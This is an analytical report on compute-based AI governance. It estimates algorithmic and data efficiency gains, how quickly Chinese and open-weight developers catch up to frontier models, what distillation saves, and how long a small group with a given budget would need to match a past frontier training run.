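Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) studied how the gains from algorithmic improvements depend on scale in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, to find out whether hardware restrictions can stop progress. They call an improvement compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at high compute.

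They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They added improvements to a baseline model and counted the steps each version needed to match the baseline's final loss. A gain of 2 means the version needed half as many steps as the baseline. If a version never reached that loss, they compared how quickly it and the baseline reached the version's own best loss.

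| Improvement | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

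Two of the three compute-independent improvements clearly help very small models, so developers short of chips can still make some gains. But their combined benefit roughly halved when the model doubled in size. That makes the label "independent" doubtful, since the improvements seem to help smaller runs more.

The evidence on compute-dependent improvements is weaker. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify how a Transformer relates tokens. Both made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about level with the baseline, so the experiment did not reach a scale where either gave a clear gain. The reported losses also conflict with the table, because both versions of the larger model had a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition.

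FlashAttention, by contrast, reorganises the calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, but it barely changes the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Improvements like this weaken barriers based on cost or chips but have no effect on thresholds set in FLOP.

### Cheap models that match expensive ones

Some recent models took less compute to train than such slow progress would seem to allow. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while a version of Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse took 30.8 million. They use this elevenfold difference as their upper estimate of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed more controlled comparisons and estimated a gain of 2× or less.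 Most of the difference between the two models probably has other causes, such as better data.

DeepSeek-V3 wasn't a small training run either. Like gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen models in the previous section, it took well over 10²³ FLOP. These models show that the compute needed can fall quickly at that scale, which matters for outsiders with a data centre, but they are little evidence of whether it falls as quickly for hobbyists.

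Nanochat, a model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a better test case for small groups. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and training it takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs about $73. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, training uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost has fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years.

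Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how this fall might break down:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from engineering that makes better use of the hardware
- 8× from better data

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he didn't check them in detail. Only the algorithms and data clearly reduce the number of operations. Together they give a factor of 40, or about 1.7× a year.

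Gundlach finds a similar rate in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contest keeps the data fixed and the model size nearly constant, which isolates the effect of algorithms better than most comparisons do. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.61 a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 30-fold in total. The gains looked slightly smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

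This is close to the 1.58× from the LSTM experiments, but Gundlach finds the match suspicious. From 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the implied gain is 6.8× for the contest and only 2.9× for the experiments. Some of the contest's gains may come from tricks that suit one small model and one target.

### Byrnes's breakdown and its critics

Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Chinchilla scaling, have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He roughly estimates 3× from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× from a group of small changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2× from everything they didn't study.

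He puts other progress into four categories: methods for handling long texts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as training models to reason at length. He considers the long-text methods very important but can't quantify their effect. Engineering gains are limited because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 per cent of the time.

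This leads Byrnes to doubt a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves by about 4× a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the share of their peak speed it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers restore that share to 60 per cent, the company might record a 1.5× gain in efficiency, while an outsider would see more compute and the same efficiency as before.

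Commenters on the essay objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes accepted this in part but still thinks Amodei's view implies a gain of at least 3,000× over the seven years, which he finds implausible.

Another objection is that the ablations covered only a handful of changes. Recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3 use dozens of others, and one commenter estimated that a single newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) is worth about 2×. One of the ablation study's co-authors replied that these changes fall outside the period it covers, which ends in 2023. The study therefore doesn't measure how fast algorithms have improved since then.

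The most serious objection to compute barriers is that post-training for reasoning can make a small model outperform a much larger one that lacks it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Byrnes treats this shift as a separate kind of progress, so his 10× limit is best understood as applying to only one source of gains.

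### How much comes from better data?

Better data is the main rival explanation for recent progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge suggests testing the idea by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

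Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests combinations of training recipes and data, using one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The models were trained with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency by 12× and better recipes by 3.7×.

Changing both together produced a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so either the two overlap substantially or the measurements are noisy. The joint rate is close to the other estimates for small models.

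The experiment may underestimate new recipes, because many were designed to keep very large runs stable, and that benefit doesn't appear at 10¹⁹ FLOP. It may also overestimate how much better data helps frontier models. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large model needs so much text that a strict filter leaves too little, and repeating the same pages many times works less well than adding new ones. If the benefit does shrink with scale, this kind of data improvement favours small developers.

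The estimated gain also depends on which data improvements are counted. Karpathy matched GPT-2 on a test of common-sense sentence completion with about a third to a tenth as many training tokens, depending on the model's size. Gundlach notes that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of text many times, which wastes compute. He puts the gain from better text alone at 2× to 4×. When he includes all the changes in how developers choose and use data, his estimate of the overall rate at small scale rises from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year.

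The two explanations partly concern different measures of progress. Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain falling loss on fixed text, which better training data affects only slightly. Catch-up estimates such as Scher's use benchmarks, where training on examples that resemble the test can raise scores enormously. Ho adds that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms. But he isn't convinced that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress.

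### What a small group can copy

Compute-independent improvements are the easiest to copy. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation are described in published papers, and the design and training record of every winning speedrun entry are public. The filtered text collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment are also public, so a small group can use them without doing the filtering itself. These sources probably account for most of the efficiency gain of 1.6× to 2.2× a year at small scale.

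Other methods are public but help mainly in larger runs. Anyone can follow Chinchilla scaling, but it saves almost no compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts is harder to use because the developer has to store the whole network even though only part of it is active at a time. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this requires a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, which are typical of large clusters.

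The data behind recent gains in programming and specialist work is much less accessible. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. They also commission reinforcement-learning environments, simulated settings in which a model practises a task and receives a score. Some are near-exact copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. Surge AI and Scale AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers. Ho says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including these environments.

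A small group can't afford to commission all this data and can't get it from a published paper. But an outsider who can query or download a model trained on such data can get some of the benefit through distillation, at a fraction of the original cost.

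## How quickly have outside developers caught up, and how much did they rely on existing models?

Companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have usually matched frontier models within four to eight months. They learned partly from the leaders' methods and partly from the outputs of the leaders' models. An exclusive project could withhold both, so outsiders would probably take longer to catch up with it.

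### How far behind the followers are

A published lag is usually the time since the leaders first performed as well as the follower does now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level, which is a forecast and depends on how much compute and talent each side gains.

Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, a gap of 8 points on this index.

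Estimates of how many months open models lag behind closed ones are less precise than they look, because companies release new models only every few months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 and scores 151.6. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, but more than eight if we count from GPT-5, which was almost as good. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6's score, 148 to 159, is also wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

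Government testers have found similar lags. In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Moonshot says its newer Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint US and UK assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, as Chris McGuire told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations.

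Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The latest figures are close to that average. A November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an Epoch AI report that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A December article by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, put the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

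The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies have made their models harder to distil. This is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for the newest models.

Comparing release dates also understates the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the measured lag.

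### The followers are mostly large companies

Small groups can't expect to catch up this quickly. 80,000 Hours describes the Chinese developers as technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. These developers are short of compute only in comparison with the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of the startups, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

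Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, a close predecessor of Kimi K2.6, and that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2. It puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5, but nearly 200,000 times as much as nanochat, the $73 model from the previous section.

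Training Kimi K2.5 would also have exceeded the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for everyone outside MAGIC. The American limit on remote access is looser. It allows about 750 H100s, which could complete the same training run in about seven and a half months at 40 per cent of their peak speed, though a developer would need more compute for experiments.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

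The best-known case of catching up with less compute is DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, and several other developers followed within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it came close to o1 on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning used relatively little compute. Epoch AI also warns that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

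At an efficiency factor of 10, ordinary progress would take a year to produce a tenfold saving. DeepSeek needed only months, so some of the difference in compute probably has other causes. OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed, or DeepSeek may have learned something from OpenAI's success. OpenAI had also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delay was probably longer than the release dates suggest. Even so, a method can spread quickly once other developers know it works. Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though this is only word of mouth.

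Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each, he asks whether it helps followers more than leaders, because a method that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. That is the right test for whether outsiders can compete at the frontier, but it is too strict for a government that wants to keep them below a fixed capability, because a method that helps everyone equally still brings outsiders closer to that capability.

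### Inventing new methods

A shortage of compute gives developers a strong reason to look for more efficient techniques. DeepSeek has found several, including a form of attention that needs less memory. Ho suggests that followers may also take more risks with new methods, because they have less to lose from a failed training run than a leader does.

He still doubts that followers innovate faster than the leaders. Developers need a lot of compute to test whether a method works at scale, and the leaders spend most of theirs on experiments. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The biggest advances of recent years, including modern Transformer language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

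Still, invention is the only one of the three routes that could take a follower past the leaders, and the one that an exclusive project could do least to block by keeping its work secret.

### Copying the leaders' methods

A developer that copies methods others have already found could in principle avoid much of the cost of research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to finding out what works, including experiments that failed.

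Followers don't seem to save nearly that much in practice. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Even a developer who understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. The leaders also learn from other developers, by reading the papers that open developers publish and hiring researchers from smaller laboratories.

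Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Before DeepMind published its method, a small academic team knew only the broad outline of the design, but it built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. RoseTTAFold scored 80 per cent on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. Secrecy gave DeepMind only a short lead over a similar, though less accurate, program.

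Developers trying to catch up can also buy some of what they would otherwise have to develop. ChinaTalk notes that frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, and that suppliers often sell the same products more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months later. Methods also spread through blog posts, conversations between researchers, and theft.

### What distillation saves

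In the original form of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. The term now also covers training on text the teacher has written, which requires only ordinary access to the teacher. The student's developer chooses the prompts, so it can target particular skills (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). Much distillation is legitimate, such as when companies make smaller versions of their own models.

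Some of the best public evidence on the effects of distillation comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training set had about 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The trained models were tested on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

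| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The smallest student keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Ho estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. He finds such a large difference suspicious, and thinks results on one or two benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability.

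The students had also already been trained with a lot of compute. By the rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If Alibaba originally trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is over 4,000 times the compute used for the distillation and nearly as much as R1 took. Distillation therefore required very little compute from anyone who could download Qwen2.5, but this experiment doesn't show that a developer could build a comparable model from scratch with so little.

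In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy researchers, Epoch AI points out that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. Official figures can therefore miss the teacher's contribution and the compute used to train it. The essay's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute.

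Ho relies on two cases for evidence that distillation produces savings across a broad range of tasks. The first is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. The second is OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

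Ho concludes from this that distillation can probably cut a follower's compute several-fold, but less than tenfold. He calls this a weak guess. The savings in the two cases are in tokens and parameters, and it isn't clear how either translates into compute. A developer who wants only a narrow skill can save much more, which is worrying if the dangerous capability is narrow.

### The limits of distillation

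In distillation, the student model has to be large enough to reproduce the teacher model's capabilities. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of capabilities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, concludes that chip controls also make distillation less useful, because they keep the followers' models small compared with the American models used as teachers. A small group with little compute would face the same problem unless it could start from a large open-weight model.

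Imitation is also only one part of modern training. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge writes that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. He attributes the large gains in capability to this reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successes and failures. Developers trying to catch up still need the practice environments and compute for that stage.

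Millidge also doubts that Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as their use of it suggests. China has plenty of experts who could write training data, but copying from a model is much cheaper and easier. If American companies cut off access to their models, Chinese developers might pay more for data and still make progress.

American companies have reported large-scale distillation of their models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cites a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with its models. Ho roughly estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan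 Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

How much these campaigns helped is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Nathan Lambert, who studies how developers train language models, thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judged the impact "very mixed" after looking at what the three companies in Anthropic's first report had used its models for. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal.

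### Where the 13–14 month estimate comes from

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6–7 months behind American ones and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It calls this reliance "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. The term covers distillation as well as copied methods, cheaper data and theft.

The first figure is roughly Epoch AI's average lag. The second relies on an IFP estimate, which ChinaTalk describes as follows:

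1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. Evidence such as the R1 experiments suggests that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's measurement. ChinaTalk's author thinks drafting is worth slightly more than 6.5 months, because it includes more than distillation. The headline range seems to leave out the two months the author adds for unreleased models.

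In a simple model, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once the product of its compute and efficiency has grown 16-fold. For this to take 13 months, the product must grow by 16^(12/13), or about 13×, a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it did in the data Whitfill and colleagues used, efficiency must be improving by a little over 3× a year.

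With an efficiency factor of 10, the same follower would need only about nine months. The measured lag is six to seven months, so drafting would save two or three months, not the six or seven that a doubling implies. The estimate that China's lag would double therefore fits the older, slower rates of progress better than the faster ones that recent benchmarks suggest.

The size of the compute gap is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one, and IFP's policy report puts it at ten to one. In the simple model, with compute and algorithmic efficiency together still growing 13× a year, a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress, which would leave four or five months to be explained by drafting off existing models.

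IFP's report says the United States is about eight months ahead and that stopping distillation could add about seven more. It attributes the seven months to an estimate from American industry, which has an interest in the answer. Saif Khan, a researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he co-wrote IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and colleagues, so his view isn't independent support.

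In terms of compute, though, the estimate agrees with Ho's. If distillation recovers half of the lead that a 16-fold compute advantage provides, it is worth a factor of 4, since 4 × 4 = 16, which is several-fold but less than tenfold. Both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a secret project could withhold

If a project like MAGIC took over frontier development and kept its models and methods secret, outsiders would still have every open-weight model released before then, including any with dangerous capabilities. People around the world have copies, and no government could delete them all. Based on the average lag Epoch AI found, the best of these models would be about four months behind the frontier when the secrecy began.

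Outsiders would lose their supply of better models to distil from. They could still distil from the old open-weight models, which would help small groups approach the level of the best of those models but would do little to take anyone beyond it. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, reportedly banned his laboratory from distilling other companies' models partly for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let them surpass it.

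Outsiders could still improve the old models through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, and raised its AIME score from 10 to 71 per cent. The Epoch AI essay on compute metrics estimates that this step took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. If R1's total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP was split in the same proportion, the step took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below MAGIC's proposed cap, so an outsider who had already downloaded the base model could legally repeat the step if officials counted only new training.

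A project that published nothing would be harder to copy, but not impossible. RoseTTAFold's developers needed only a broad outline of AlphaFold 2, and outsiders would have even less to work from. People who left the project could still talk about its methods. Spies could also steal the models themselves, and a single theft could wipe out the lead that secrecy had created. IFP says that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal the parameters of leading models, and that companies can't currently prevent it.

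Developers can slow their followers without complete secrecy. ChinaTalk considers a scenario in which American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months of testing. Chinese companies would then get access to the American models they learn from six months later, so the gap between the two sides' best models might hardly change.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning that their models produce before answering, and try to detect customers who are collecting training data from the models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the amount collected by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them.

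Developers can already get around some restrictions on existing models. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers who provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of them also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. When a model works on software, customers can see the edits it makes and the tests it runs even if its reasoning is hidden. A developer trying to catch up can check that code by running it and then use it for training. A project that let no outsider use its models would prevent all of this.

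The new defences may give an early indication of how much followers depend on the leaders' outputs. But the United States tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that policymakers should focus on what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Estimating that gap depends on separating what China develops itself from what it gets from the United States.

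### What this means for measured catch-up rates

The efficiency factors reported earlier come from a fairly open market, so they are probably too high for capabilities that a secret project reaches first.

Losing access to new teacher models would mainly cause a one-off setback. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a new capability by a factor of 4, developers without it would need four times as much, and further efficiency gains would then reduce the requirement from that higher level. With compute held fixed, they would make up the difference in about seven months if efficiency improved by a factor of 10 a year, or about 15 months if it improved by a factor of 3.

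A one-off saving from distillation can inflate measured yearly rates of progress. Scher's data cover two and a half years, and his median estimate was 16× a year. If distillation contributed nothing to the earliest models in the data but made the latest ones four times as efficient, the median without that saving would be about 9× a year. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much distillation contributed to each model, but it suggests that progress would remain fast even without new teacher models.

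Losing access to new methods could have a more lasting effect, because every later model that outsiders trained would lack the ideas kept inside the project. None of these estimates measures that loss separately.

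## How long until a small group could train a past frontier model?

Suppose a leader trains a model today with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, a group with $1 million to spend on computing could afford to match that model in two to four years. A group with $10 million could do so in one to two years. These figures cover only the final training run. Judging by one startup's costs, a real project would have to wait another nine to 17 months.

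### The waiting-time formula

Let C be the compute that the leader used and B the compute that the outsider can afford now. The gap between them closes in two ways. Better algorithms and data divide the compute needed by the efficiency factor g each year. Cheaper computing multiplies the amount the outsider can afford by a second factor, h. After t years, the capability takes C/gᵗ FLOP and the outsider can afford B × hᵗ. The wait ends when the two are equal:

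C / gᵗ = B × hᵗ

This rearranges to (g × h)ᵗ = C/B, and taking logarithms gives the wait in years:

t = ln(C/B) / (ln g + ln h)

If g is 3 and h is 1.4, an outsider who can afford a hundredth of C would have to wait about 3.2 years (4.61 / 1.44).

If the leader trained its model s years ago, the compute needed has already fallen by a factor of gˢ. The remaining wait is then (ln(C/B) − s × ln g) / (ln g + ln h).

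The formula assumes that:

- g and h stay constant, and g is the same for the outsider's small run as for the leader's large one.
- The outsider gets better methods and data as soon as anyone else has them.
- The leader didn't waste compute. If it did, the outsider needs less than C/gᵗ and waits a shorter time.
- The outsider's budget stays the same in dollars, and all of it pays for chips for one successful run.
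- Cost is the only obstacle. Under a legal cap in FLOP, B is the cap and h is 1, because cheaper chips don't raise the cap.
- The outsider starts from scratch. If someone has already released an open-weight model with the capability, the outsider can download it and doesn't have to wait at all.

### How much compute a dollar buys

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40 per cent of this peak, the same assumption as in earlier sections, one chip performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Renting one cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a million dollars buys about 339,000 chip-hours, or 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, rounded to 5 × 10²³ in the rest of this section.

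The hourly price of renting an H100 varies with the seller and the contract. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, $1 million buys 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A customer who signed a one-year contract in March paid about $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At that price, $1 million buys 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

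Newer chips don't necessarily provide more computing power per dollar. Nvidia's B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, 3.7 times the price of an H100, but is only about twice as fast, according to VentureBeat. At Nebius's prices, the B300 costs 2.1 times as much as the H100, so the two provide about the same computing power per dollar.

The factor h depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300.

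That estimate is for buying chips, but a small group would probably rent them, and rents have recently stopped falling. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of renting an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, $2.79 in July 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites other data showing that rents since January 2026 have risen by 35 per cent for the H100 and 120 per cent for the newer B200. For renters, h may have been below 1 this year. The table below uses h = 1.4, slightly less than Epoch AI's rate, on the assumption that rents eventually follow the price of chips.

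### Waiting times for three budgets

The table gives the wait in years from the day the leader trains its model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of California's threshold, would cost about $200 million at November's rental prices, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about $1 billion. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models grows about 5× a year, so growing from the smaller run to the larger one would take about a year.

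| Leader's compute | Outsider's budget | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 million | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $10 million | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $1 million | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $10 million | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

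If $1 million bought 6 × 10²³ FLOP, as it did on a one-year contract in March, the wait for the smaller run would be 3.6 years at g = 3 and 1.9 years at g = 10. Using this price changes each wait by only about a month.

For an older model, part of the wait is already over. GPT-5, released 16 months ago, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A group with $1 million would have to wait another 2.4 years to match it if g = 3, or about eight months if g = 10.

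A limit on chips can lengthen the wait for richer outsiders. A developer with $10 million can rent about 3.4 million H100-hours. The American rule on remote access allows the companies it covers the equivalent of about 750 H100s, and using those hours on that many chips would take six months. A $100 million run would take more than five years, so the rule would constrain a developer that rich more than the price would.

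### Which input matters most

The efficiency factor, g, is the largest source of uncertainty. For the group with $1 million and a target of 10²⁶ FLOP, raising g from 2 to 20 cuts the wait from 5.1 years to 1.6. Raising the budget a hundredfold at g = 3 has a similar effect, cutting the wait from 3.7 years to 0.5.

Errors in C and B matter less because the formula uses the logarithm of their ratio. If the outsider's computing costs twice as much as expected, the wait grows by about six months at g = 3 and three months at g = 10, whatever the size of the budget. A fivefold error in the leader's compute changes the wait by 13 months at g = 3 and seven months at g = 10.

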